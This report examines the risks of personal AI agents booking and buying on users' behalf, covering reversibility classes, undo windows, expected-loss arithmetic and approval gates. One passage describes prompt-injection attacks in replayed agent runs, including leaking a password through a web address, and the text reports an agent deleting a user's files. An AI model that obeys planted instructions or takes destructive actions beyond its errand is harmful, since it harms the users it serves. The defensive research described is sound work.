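# AI agents for everyday personal tasks: the risks of delegating bookings and purchases, and how to limit what an agent may do

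## How an AI agent carries out a booking or purchase

A personal AI agent is a program that runs errands for a person by acting in their accounts and on websites. It might reserve a table, order groceries, answer an email or cancel a subscription. Personal agents became a mass-market product in the autumn of 2026, when Meta released Muse and OpenAI released a line of agents named Dots. Whether an agent should act alone or stop and ask depends on what it is doing at that point in the errand, and it is usually doing more than the user sees.

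### The agent loop

An agent uses the same kind of large language model as a chatbot but, as Sataua explains in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026), runs it in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model text containing the user's request, a record of what has happened so far and a list of possible actions, such as "search the calendar" or "click this button". The model replies with one action. The program carries it out, adds the result to the text and gives it back to the model. This repeats until the model replies that the errand is finished or that it needs something from the user. A simple booking might take a few dozen rounds.

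The model only proposes actions, and other software executes them, so a designer can add a check between the two steps. In Meta's agent Muse, a separate system called Sentinel does this. Muse can suggest an action, but Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Dots have a comparable check, which OpenAI calls auto-review.

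The record also grows with each round. The clinic's web page, a stranger's email and the user's own calendar all go into the same block of text, and the model works from all of it. If the agent misreads a date early on, it will probably still treat that date as fact many rounds later.

Events other than a user's message can also start the loop. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* describes tasks that run automatically when a new Gmail message arrives. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app.

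### Three ways of acting

The tidiest way for an agent to act is through a software interface, which a company provides so that other programs can use its service. The user links an email, calendar or shopping account to the agent (a "connected account"), and the agent then sends structured requests such as "list events between these dates". The company can limit which requests it accepts. Google, for instance, grants access in pieces called scopes, and OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* warns of permission errors when someone has enabled an action in ChatGPT but nobody has approved the matching scope at Google.

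Many dentists and small shops offer no such interface, or none that the agent can reach. For these, the agent uses a browser, where it looks at the page, clicks and types. This works on far more sites but restricts the agent less, because a logged-in browser can generally do whatever the account holder can do. Some businesses object to agents using their sites. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Amazon has blocked Muse's shopping attempts on the ground that the agent did not identify itself properly. The restaurant-booking service Resy has said that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

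The last way is to contact a person by email, chat or phone. A sentence like "yes, Tuesday works" can make the commitment without a form or "confirm" button, and is harder for a checking system to recognise than a click on a payment page. It may also be unclear who is speaking. Meta ran an internal experiment in which human contractors handled Muse's calls, and rolled it back after employees raised privacy concerns.

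### Muse, Dots and their rivals

Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. Not all of them necessarily use it regularly, so the number who give Muse errands every week could be much smaller. On December 7 Meta announced Muse's arrival in the EU, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) gives a ski weekend in the French Alps as a sample booking. Most users pay nothing, but heavier users can subscribe for $20 or $100 a month.

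Each Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser. According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, it connects to Meta's own apps, Google Workspace (including Gmail and Google Calendar), Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Spotify, Apple Health and other services. Muse can also build its own connection to any service with a public software interface. For payment it can use Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe.

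Muse makes unprompted suggestions based on what it remembers about the user. If the user has linked OpenTable or Ticketmaster, it can message them about a restaurant reservation or a concert and then book with one click, as Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* describes. It also carries out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. It checks with the user before sending an email or buying something, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

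On September 29, OpenAI launched Dots, agents inside ChatGPT that each have their own cloud computer. Individuals first needed a Pro plan, but on December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). A dot can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and, with permission, can work directly on its owner's laptop (Riley, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). The connections that matter most for personal errands came later in the autumn: iCloud mail and calendars in October, then a payment wallet and connected medical records in November, the last two for US users (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

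When a dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help. Its connections are read-only while it does this, so it can read an inbox but cannot send anything from it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier, reads the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Purchases also need approval, and users must change their own passwords.

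Forlini says the startup Instinct offers something similar. Fried also mentions Instinct in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (2026), and judges that Apple's revamped Siri is not really an agent yet. OpenClaw, another agent platform, takes more technical skill to set up and can access the user's own machine. Axios reports that an OpenClaw agent with access to its user's email deleted files from her Mac.

### One errand, step by step

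Suppose a user types: "Book me a dental check-up in the next two weeks, in the morning if possible, somewhere that takes my insurance." The agent has access to the user's calendar, a browser and a stored card. The steps vary by clinic but are roughly as follows.

1. *Read the calendar.* The agent needs to know which mornings are free. What it typically receives is every event in the period, with titles, places and guests, so a job interview or a therapy session comes along with the gaps between them. The data passes from the calendar company to the agent's cloud computer and into the model's text. The user has made no commitment to anyone, but the copying has already happened. Sataua quotes Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, who says there is "no taking back" what an agent has already seen. The campaign group behind Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic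 AI respect our needs for privacy* has a related worry, that such services store the data beyond the user's reach.

2. *Find a clinic that takes the insurance.* This takes the name of the insurer and the plan, plus a rough location. In the US dental cover often comes from a separate plan, so the agent also has to pick the right one. If it only searches a public directory, little leaves the user's control beyond the search terms. If it writes to four clinics to ask, four clinics learn that this person is looking for a dentist and who insures them. There is still no commitment.

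3. *Choose a slot.* The agent compares the clinic's openings with the free mornings. Almost nothing leaves at this point, and the most the user is committed to is a hold of a few minutes, which some booking systems place on a slot. The agent does make a judgement on the user's behalf, though, since the request did not say whether 8:30 across town is better than 11:00 around the corner.

4. *Enter personal details.* Name, date of birth, phone number, email address, insurance member number and the reason for the visit go into a form. Some forms also ask about medications and allergies. When the agent submits it, the information goes to the clinic and often to whichever company runs the booking page. This is the largest disclosure to outsiders in the whole errand, and it looks like routine typing.

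5. *Leave a card for the no-show fee.* Many clinics charge patients who miss an appointment or cancel late, and want a card on file for that purpose. The agent need not hand over the real number. Link generates a one-time-use card, and OpenAI's wallet supplies a substitute credential after showing the user the merchant, the items, the total and the selected card. Both fit an ordinary purchase better than they fit this case. The total today is zero, and what the user takes on is a conditional debt whose size appears somewhere in the clinic's terms. Whether a one-time card would even work for a fee charged three weeks later is not obvious.

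6. *Confirm.* The clinic takes the slot off its list, and the user is now bound by the cancellation policy and by any consent boxes the agent ticked on the way. On many sites steps 4 to 6 are a single form with a single button, so the disclosure, the debt and the booking all happen in the same click. The click may also fail to produce a booking. OpenAI warns wallet users that their approval alone does not confirm an order, and that they should check for the merchant's own confirmation.

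7. *Write the calendar entry.* The agent needs permission to change the calendar here, where step 1 needed only permission to read it. The time and place go back to the calendar company and become visible to anyone who shares the calendar. The entry commits the user to nothing new, but the user will rely on it. If it is a day off, the user misses the appointment and the clinic charges the card from step 5.

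The agent reads private data from the first step and makes commitments near the end. An approval request just before step 6 can stop a bad booking, but by then the agent has already read the calendar and shared the insurance details with the clinics it contacted.

A purchase follows the same pattern as a booking but has fewer steps. The agent searches, compares, fills a basket, enters a delivery address, pays and checks for a confirmation. The main difference is that payment is immediate.

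### Autonomy, access and consequence

Discussions of how much to trust an agent tend not to distinguish between its autonomy, its access and the consequence of its errors. *Autonomy* is how much the agent does without asking its user. *Access* covers which accounts the agent can reach, whether it can change them or only read them, and what it can spend. *Consequence* is the harm that remains, to the user or anyone else, if nobody corrects an error.

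An agent's autonomy and access can vary independently. A dot doing research nobody asked for has a lot of autonomy, but its access is read-only. A Muse agent that can send email and pay by card has wide access but little autonomy for those two actions. Settings pages also separate the two. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options such as "Always ask" and "Allow read actions", and notes that these do not connect accounts or grant permissions at the provider. The options control when ChatGPT asks for approval, while the connections determine what it can reach. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech whom Sataua interviewed, compares using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list", with the risk depending on which keys are handed over.

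The consequences of an errand depend on the user's circumstances, and no settings page has a control for that. Most errands are low-stakes. LifeVal, the test OpenAI uses to track how well its agents do everyday jobs, includes booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, and most mistakes in those tasks lose the user a few dollars or a few minutes. But the same errand can be much riskier for some users. Most people can change a badly chosen dental slot with a phone call, but for a patient who needs a dentist's clearance before heart surgery, it could delay the operation. If someone shares a calendar with a partner they are secretly preparing to leave, the entry in step 7 shows the partner where they will be on Tuesday at 8:30. Even selling a used keyboard can put the user at risk. One Muse user's attempt ended with a stranger outside his house late at night.

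Such cases are presumably rare, but the number of errands is large. If 10 million people each delegated one errand a week, and one errand in ten thousand had an unusually bad outcome, there would be a thousand such outcomes a week. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody has published the real rate. The agent also has little information for telling the dangerous errands from the rest, because the heart patient and the person with a sore tooth may type the same request.

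## Which actions can be undone

A user can usually do something about an agent's mistake, such as cancelling a restaurant table or returning a pair of shoes, but remedies differ widely in how much they restore. It is therefore more useful to ask how far an action can be undone than whether it can be. Deleting a calendar entry may leave the calendar exactly as it was, while cancelling a flight may return the fare less a fee. If the agent sends an email by mistake, the user can write to apologise, but the original stays in the recipient's inbox.

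### Five grades of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes, from R0 (nothing changes) to R4 (nobody can undo the change). It mostly classifies software tools, so the errands in this table are only illustrations.

| Class | What recovery takes | An errand of this kind | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up a restaurant's opening hours | Act alone |
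| R1, restorable | Putting the recorded earlier state back | Moving an entry in a calendar nobody else sees | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and knowable cost, that leads to a state the user accepts | Booking a hotel room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing an account that only customer support can reopen | Ask every time |
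| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Emailing a diagnosis to the wrong person | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if the user can restore the earlier state exactly. This requires a complete record of that state and the ability to restore it without anyone else's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose an agent mistakenly moves a dental appointment in the user's calendar from Tuesday to Wednesday. The move is R1 if the calendar keeps the old time, the user can edit the entry, and nobody else has seen the change. If the history records only "event changed", the user may not know what to restore. If the entry is in a partner's calendar that the user can only view, the partner has to fix it. And if the partner has already seen "Wednesday" and hired a babysitter for that morning, moving the entry back does not cancel the babysitter.

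Disclosure is irreversible because of the condition about outsiders. If the agent emails an insurance number to the wrong clinic, the clinic may agree to delete the message, but that doesn't undo the harm. The receptionist who read the message still knows what it said, and the user can't check for a forwarded copy or a printout. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. Someone who deploys their system can lower the class of other actions for a documented reason, but not the class of a disclosure.

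An R4 action isn't necessarily serious, though. Telling a restaurant to expect four guests is also a disclosure, and nobody minds. But a compensable action can do a lot of damage before anyone compensates for it.

The scheme is also hard to apply to bookings, because an action takes the class of its worst effect and nearly every booking form gives an outsider a name and phone number. Read strictly, the rule would put almost every booking in R4, and the agent could book almost nothing alone. Waghmare and Sufi use a looser convention when a change only notifies someone incidentally, and they admit that the boundary needs clearer guidance. For errands, it seems better to grade the commitment and the disclosure separately. A dental appointment is compensable because it can be cancelled, but the clinic would still have the patient's insurance number.

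Restoring an earlier state can also erase later changes. In one experiment, a program edited a text file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the program then restored its saved copy. This erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A more careful method removed only the program's edit and kept the later one, but it left the file unchanged when both edits touched the same line. Similarly, an agent that restores yesterday's calendar would erase a school meeting that the user's partner added this morning.

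Small technical details can also affect whether an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box, but Safari did not, and all three lost text in a richer editor. If an agent closes a half-finished insurance form, the user may therefore have to type it again, depending on the browser and the form.

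### What the agent knows and what it has changed

An agent partway through an errand has changed both its own working text and the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats these changes separately. The working text holds everything the agent knows, and a program can always cut it back to an earlier point. The agent's effects on accounts, shops and other people may be reversible, compensable or neither.

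They conclude that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". If a user changes their mind after the agent has taken a conflicting compensable step, somebody has to pay for the compensation. After a conflicting irreversible step, no plan can deliver everything the user now wants. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the result means that a more capable model will not help once an irreversible step is taken. A tool with a proper cancellation function would help, as would a plan that leaves the irreversible steps until last. In the dental errand, an agent could check a public directory for clinics that accept the insurance before it writes to any of them.

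Zhai and colleagues also tested what an agent should do when the user changes the request midway. They simulated tasks such as planning an event or arranging travel, with new instructions that contradicted something the agent had already done. Their method keeps every step before the first conflict, counteracts the steps from there on, and plans the rest again. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run. Undoing everything and starting over scored 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance, but discarded 11.41 steps. On a real trip, those steps might include a hotel booking that still suited the user.

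An agent that had the revised request from the start scored 3.79. Some of that gap probably comes from the difficulty of replanning rather than from irreversible actions. The tools were also simulated, so the test involved no real hotel charges.

Letting an agent read private information can be only partly undone. Removing a diary entry from the model's context stops the model from using it, but does not delete the copy on the provider's servers.

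The two papers disagree about sent email. Zhai and colleagues list it as compensable because the sender can follow up with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi would put a message to an outsider in R4. Each answer suits a different kind of email. If the agent gives a friend the wrong time for dinner, a correction repairs nearly all the damage, provided the friend reads it before setting out. If it tells an employer that the user is pregnant, a correction can't help, because the information is true and the employer can't unlearn it.

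### How well the classes hold up

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. They put 333 tools in R0. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in R4, compared with 31 in R1 and 18 in R2. These counts don't measure what fraction of an ordinary user's errands are irreversible, because the collection includes services for programmers, such as GitHub, and counts each tool once however often agents use it.

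The labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. This was a weak check, because Sufi approved an AI system's suggestions in batches for most of them. Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original label, while 67 were higher, meaning less reversible, and six were lower. Of the 34 tools labelled R4, 30 kept that label, compared with just one of the 31 labelled R1. Recognising an action that nobody can take back appears to be fairly easy, but being sure that an action can be undone exactly appears to be much harder.

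Tool makers attach simpler hints to their products, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi found comparable hints for 481 tools and converted them into classes. These classes differed from their own labels for 118 tools, and for 61 of those the difference would have changed whether the agent had to ask the user. None of the hints covers actions that the user can cancel for a fee. A programmer's agent may rarely need that category, but it includes most hotel bookings and many restaurant reservations and flights.

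Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where different rules would have made the agent stop and ask. In 949 of the runs, researchers had planted hidden instructions for the agent to obey, an attack called prompt injection. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those they could tie the success to a particular action.

Their "session-aware" gate requires the user's approval before any action in R2 or above. It also tracks whether the agent has read any data. Once the agent has, the gate treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. Loading a web page counts as such an action because a web address can contain text, so an agent tricked into opening an attacker's address can send the attacker a password in it.

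This gate would have stopped all 29 harmful actions, while a plain rule that allows reading and requires approval before every change would have stopped 18. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, both would have prompted the user about 1.6 times per run (1,904 prompts in total for the gate and 1,895 for the plain rule).

This result is narrow. Every run used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current agents probably fall for different attacks. The gate's 11 extra catches all depend on treating web reading as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated it as ordinary reading, its catches fell back to 18. All 11 also come from a simulated Slack workplace. In the ordinary airline, retail and travel runs, which look most like personal errands, the gate and the plain rule prompted the user the same number of times.

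That is a little disappointing for a five-class scheme, but the replay left out the feature most likely to help, a pre-approved budget for R2 actions. Without one, a booking with a $10 cancellation fee needed a prompt just like any other change. A replay also can't show whether a user would have refused when asked.

### Looking for a way back before acting

Instead of giving each tool a label, a program can look for a specific way to undo an action before the agent takes it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that does this. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool reverses or compensates for it and under what conditions. When the agent proposes an action, the gate searches this list for a sequence of steps leading back and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The score for a compensating step is

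*confidence in the entry × (1 − loss)*,

where the loss is a number the person has chosen for something like a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 the step scores 0.855. With a loss of 0.3 it scores 0.665. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings it to zero. The gate refuses anything below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six fairly small models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest scored lower. On the shop tasks, five of the six models scored lower with the gate than without it.

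The shop results plausibly reflect what the gate blocked most often, which was returns and exchanges. Its list marks these as having outside effects that nobody can reverse, but a return is how a customer undoes a purchase, and a customer who asks for one wants it to be final. A rule that checks only whether the next action can be undone can therefore stop the user from undoing the previous one. An agent has reason to hesitate before an irreversible action when it is unsure what the user wants, but much less reason when the request is clear.

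It is also uncertain whether the search itself helped. In another test on the airline tasks, the researchers limited the gate's search to exact inverses. Their airline list contains none, so the gate refused nearly every change, yet the agent's score still rose by 0.087. With the full gate, it rose by 0.080 in the same set of tests. Refusing almost everything therefore did as well as searching, at least for a small model that often made wrong changes.

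A less restrictive option is to let the agent act but tell the user what an undo can and cannot restore. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system that marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. Before a requested rollback, it shows the user which steps it can restore and which effects will remain. TaskVM restored the protected earlier state in 4 of 6 trials, while two ordinary agents did so in none of their 8. Those agents had no restore command, so the comparison mostly confirms that an undo function has to be built in. TaskVM's two failures also suggest that the result of a rollback needs to be checked.

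### The undo windows of ordinary errands

Most remedies are available only for a limited time. The "undo window" is the period in which the user can still cancel an action or offset it cheaply. Once it closes, the action moves to a worse class. The user can use only the part of the window that remains after they notice the mistake. If an agent makes a wrong booking at 2 a.m. and the user notices at 9 a.m., a 24-hour window has 17 hours left, but a one-hour window closed at 3 a.m.

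*Email* has the shortest undo window of any common errand. Gmail lets a sender take a message back for up to 30 seconds, according to a magazine published by the software vendor TinyFish. Gmail doesn't deliver the message during that time, so the action is fully restorable. After that, it is a disclosure. Outlook's recall function works only within the sender's own organisation, and it can't reach a forwarded copy or a screenshot. Thirty seconds is long enough for someone who spots a typo while pressing "send", but not for a user who reads a summary of the agent's emails in the evening. An agent that sends through a software interface may not get the delay. It is safer to have the agent write a draft without sending it, since the user can delete a draft at any time before it is sent.

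*Restaurant tables* can often be cancelled free of charge until a deadline, after which the restaurant may charge the card on file. Terms vary, and a popular restaurant may take a deposit or full payment at booking. Even a free cancellation can be impossible to undo, because if the agent cancels a table by mistake, another party may take it within minutes. Cancelling a scarce reservation can therefore be riskier than making one.

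Clinics also require notice of cancellation and charge a fee for missed appointments. If a clinic requires 24 hours' notice and charges $50, the user can cancel an 8:30 Tuesday appointment free of charge until 8:30 on Monday. After that, a mistaken booking costs $50. If the clinic takes cancellations only by phone, the real deadline might be Friday afternoon, when the receptionist goes home. An agent that books such an appointment could add the cancellation deadline to the calendar too, so that the user knows when to cancel by.

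The right to undo a flight booking in the United States is more limited than many travellers expect. For tickets bought at least seven days before departure, an airline must either give a full refund for cancellations made within 24 hours or hold the fare for 24 hours without payment, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*. Under the regulation itself, *Customer Service Plan* in eCFR (the online edition of US federal rules), the 24 hours start when the reservation is made.

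An airline needs to offer only one of the two, so if it offers the hold and the agent pays straight away, the user may have no right to a refund. The rule also excludes tickets bought through online travel agencies and other third parties, so an agent that saves $12 by using a comparison site may give up the guaranteed window without telling the user. An AI agent that fills in the airline's own form is presumably making a direct purchase, although this could change if the AI company starts selling tickets itself. The rule doesn't cover corrections. If the agent misspells a passenger's name, the airline can charge to fix it, and the user can avoid that charge only by cancelling and buying again at whatever the fare is by then.

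Airlines can offer more generous refunds than the federal minimum, but they can also withdraw them. American Airlines used to give 24-hour refunds on tickets bought as little as two days before departure. Since July 29, 2026, it has required at least seven days (Corry, 2026, *American Airlines tightens 24-hour refund policy to federal minimum*). The airline calculates this in Coordinated Universal Time, so a booking made in the evening in California could miss the limit by a few hours. A language model trained on the old policy could produce outdated refund terms, so the agent needs to read the current ones before it pays.

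Shop purchases are usually the easiest to undo. Buyers in the US depend mainly on the shop's own returns policy, which often allows several weeks but may exclude sale items or opened goods. In the EU, the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 generally lets people who buy goods online withdraw within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The buyer often has to pay the return postage, so returning an unwanted lamp can still cost them money.

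The EU right of withdrawal does not cover hotel rooms, car hire, catering or leisure services booked for a specific date or period, because the business has set aside capacity it may be unable to resell. The directive also gives no right of withdrawal for passenger transport or healthcare. If an agent books the wrong weekend at a hotel in the Alps, an EU user therefore has only the options the hotel's terms allow, rather than the two weeks they would have to return a wrongly ordered kettle. This matters a great deal for personal agents because dated bookings are a large part of what they are sold to do.

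### Why price is a poor guide

A spending limit, the most obvious control to give an agent, can let through actions that can't be undone. Suppose an agent may act alone below $50 but must ask above that. In an example from TinyFish's magazine, a user may be able to cancel a $4,000 hotel booking for free until Thursday, but nobody can take back a $4 automated message that confirmed availability to the wrong vendor. TinyFish has an interest in how people think about agents, but its example is consistent with the three conditions for exact restoration. The hotel agreed in advance that it might lose the reservation, while the vendor has learned something and may already have acted on it.

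Price is still useful to know because it roughly limits what a user can lose on a straightforward purchase, and expensive goods often come with better return terms. But it doesn't help assess actions that cost no money, such as sending a message, cancelling a restaurant booking or, in most cases, disclosing information.

Cheaper travel bookings are often harder to undo. The Department of Transportation notes that discounted tickets generally have the strictest rules, including no refunds, while first and business class tickets typically have the fewest restrictions. Hotels also tend to charge less to guests who give up the right to cancel. An agent told to find the cheapest option will therefore tend to choose the bookings that are hardest to undo, and a low spending limit makes this more likely. A user who wants to be able to cancel has to say so, for instance by telling the agent to book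 only refundable fares, and be willing to pay more.

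## What a mistake costs, and who bears it

Whether a refundable fare is worth the extra money depends on how often the agent books the wrong thing and how much a wrong booking costs. The same two numbers help decide whether the agent should ask before it acts. Nobody has good numbers for most errands, but rough estimates are often enough, because the expected loss from one ordinary errand can be a hundred times that from another.

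### Expected loss

The expected loss of an errand is what its mistakes cost on average, counting the many times when nothing goes wrong:

*E = p × [d × r + (1 − d) × h]*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent makes an error, and *d* is the chance that the user notices the error while it can still be undone. The money and trouble of undoing an error is *r*, and the harm from an error that isn't noticed in time is *h*. The expression in brackets is the average loss per error, and multiplying it by *p* gives the average loss per errand.

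Asking the user first reduces this loss, but only for errors the user would spot in the approval prompt. If *q* is the share they would spot, asking saves about *q × E*, so it is worthwhile when that exceeds the cost of asking. For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, reading a prompt for 20 seconds costs about 17 cents.

All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Errand | *p* | *d* | *r* | *h* | Expected loss |
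|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a restaurant table | 2% | 0.9 | $1 | $25 | $0.07 |
| Booking a non-refundable hotel room | 2% | 0 | none possible | $400 | $8.00 |
| Rearranging a day that includes a specialist appointment | 2% | 0.2 | $5 | $1,000 | $16.02 |

For the restaurant table, asking would take 17 cents' worth of the user's attention to save 7 cents, even if the user caught every error, so the agent may as well book without asking. This depends heavily on *d*, which is high here because the user has days to notice that the booking is for Friday rather than Saturday, and cancelling is nearly free. If the agent books for the same evening and *d* falls to 0.5, the expected loss rises to 26 cents, and asking is worthwhile if the user would catch about two errors in three. The result is less sensitive to the error rate. With the other inputs at their original values, the agent would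 have to get about one booking in twenty wrong before asking made sense, even if the user caught every error.

The hotel room has no undo window, so the expected loss is 2% of $400, or $8. A prompt is worthwhile here even if the user would catch only one error in fifty. With free cancellation and *d* at 0.9, the expected loss would fall to 80 cents, so a flexible rate is worth up to $7.20 extra as insurance against the agent's mistakes. If the hotel charges more than that, a prompt is the better buy, since one that catches half the errors saves $4 for 17 cents.

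The specialist appointment cost nothing to book, so a spending limit would not protect it. Suppose a user asks the agent to free up Thursday afternoon, and it cancels a cardiology appointment that the user meant to keep. The clinic may offer the slot to another patient within the hour, which is why *d* is low, and the next opening may be months away. The $1,000 is a guess at what the user would pay to avoid the delay, but a rough guess is enough. If the user would catch half the errors, asking is worthwhile whenever the harm exceeds about $20, and hardly anyone waiting for a cardiology appointment would value the harm at less than that.

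### Where the arithmetic misleads

The saving is *q × E* only if the errors a user spots in a prompt would be no easier than the others to spot afterwards. They probably would be easier. A wrong date is easy to see both in the prompt and later in the calendar, while the wrong branch of the right restaurant is easy to miss in both. If a prompt catches exactly the errors that the user would have noticed in time anyway, it saves only the cost of undoing them, which is less than 2 cents for the restaurant table. The saving for the hotel room isn't affected, because noticing the error later doesn't help. Prompts are therefore most useful before actions that the user can't undo.

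Rare disasters are harder to handle. Suppose that one restaurant booking in a million reveals someone's whereabouts to a violent former partner, and that we (crudely) value the harm at $5 million. This adds $5 to the expected loss of every booking, far more than the 7 cents, so the conclusion about even the cheapest errand in the table depends on a probability that nobody has measured. A prompt wouldn't help much either, because the booking looks correct. But most people face almost none of this risk, and those who do face it usually know, so they have reason to set much stricter rules than an average would suggest.

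Users don't know the error rate *p* either, and their own experience is a weak guide to it. After *n* errands without an error, a user can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For restaurant bookings, a hundred without an error would mean a rate below about 3%, which is low enough for the agent to stop asking for confirmation. For the hotel room, a prompt that catches half the errors is worthwhile down to an error rate of one in 1,200, so the user would need about 3,600 error-free bookings before dropping it, which is more than anyone makes. The company behind a popular agent could collect such a record quickly, but it might have to start again whenever it replaced the underlying model.

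Some harms also have no sensible dollar value, such as the damage done when an agent tells an employer about a pregnancy. A large enough figure could justify any number of prompts. The break-even method used for the specialist appointment is safer because the user only has to decide whether the harm exceeds some modest amount.

### Can a language model judge the consequences?

An agent that applied this reasoning by itself would need to estimate *h* for actions to which nobody had assigned a value in advance. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple and the University of Washington, tested whether language models could make a simpler version of that judgement about actions in phone apps.

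They first drafted a list of the ways an action can matter and revised it in four workshops with 12 experts. The resulting taxonomy has 10 general categories and 35 specific ones. Several correspond to terms in the formula. Reversibility, for example, depends on timing and on the stage an order has reached, since a customer can cancel before shipping but has to return the goods afterwards. Another category is whether the user can tell that an action worked. Someone who turns off the garden watering by phone may not learn that the command failed until the water bill arrives, so *d* is low.

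Other categories cover what the formula leaves out, such as effects on other people and whether repeating an action has a new effect. For example, an agent that receives no confirmation and presses "reserve" again may book two tables.

For the test, 15 participants explored common apps and recorded actions they thought people would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Trained annotators then rated the impact of 209 usable recordings. They rated about 27% as "minimal", meaning the agent could act without asking, 49% as "moderate", meaning they would want to confirm first, and 24% as "significant", meaning they would want to step in and do it themselves.

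The best of five language models, a version of GPT-4 that could see the screens, matched the human rating 58% of the time. A program that always answered "moderate" would have scored 49%. GPT-4 reached 58% only when given the taxonomy, worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Without them it scored 26%. The taxonomy didn't reliably help, since Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 56% without it and slightly less with it. The models often overrated harmless actions. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing the history of an empty calculator "significant".

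Scores on reversibility ranged from 47% to 67%. The question itself may explain much of the error, since the first two human annotators agreed on reversibility for only 55.5% of the recordings, compared with 95% for the overall impact level. People may find it easier to say whether they want an agent to ask them than to say how an action could be undone, although trained annotators working from shared definitions probably agree more than ordinary users would.

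Those models are long out of date. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) adapts some of the same ideas and uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to classify software tools by their consequences. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model agreed with human labels 90% of the time on the main action, 87% on whether the tool affects other people, money or the physical world, and 78% on the sensitivity of the data. It matched the full set of action labels for 69% of the tools. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy on everyday ones may be higher.

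Yan's test was also easier in that it involved classifying what kind of thing a tool can do, while Zhang and colleagues tested judgments of how much a particular action would matter. Yan's classifier uses only a tool's name, description and input format, so "send email" gets the same labels whether the message contains a dinner time or a diagnosis. Neither test shows that a current model can estimate the harm to a particular user. The latest models would probably do much better on the Apple recordings, but they would still lack facts that only the user knows, such as how long it took to get the cardiology appointment.

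If a model overrates an action, the user reads a needless prompt and loses 17 cents. If it underrates the hotel booking and skips a prompt that would have caught half the errors, the user loses about $4 on average, as much as two dozen needless prompts. It is therefore better for an agent to overrate, at least until the user stops reading the prompts and *q* falls.

### Costs that fall on other people

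So far *h* has included only the user's losses, but a restaurant also loses when a table sits empty. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, told the food site Grub Street that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors. *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026) relays this, along with the example of a table booked for five when the party was two. Some customers respond to a cancellation fee with several pages of lawyerly argument for a refund.

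This is one owner's impression, and the owner gives no rate. Staff may not recognise an agent that books correctly through a browser, so the bookings they identify as AI are likely to be the odd ones. No-shows also happen without AI agents. In data on 641,000 reservations, Bloom Intelligence's *Restaurant No-Shows in 2026* puts the no-show rate at 3.1% on Wednesdays and 4.2% on Sundays and Mondays. It finds that no-shows are concentrated among small parties and effortless online bookings, where the guest has invested little. Agents make booking even easier, which could raise the rate. They could also lower it, because an agent that reads its user's calendar can cancel as soon as plans change, and most restaurants would much prefer an early cancellation to a no-show.

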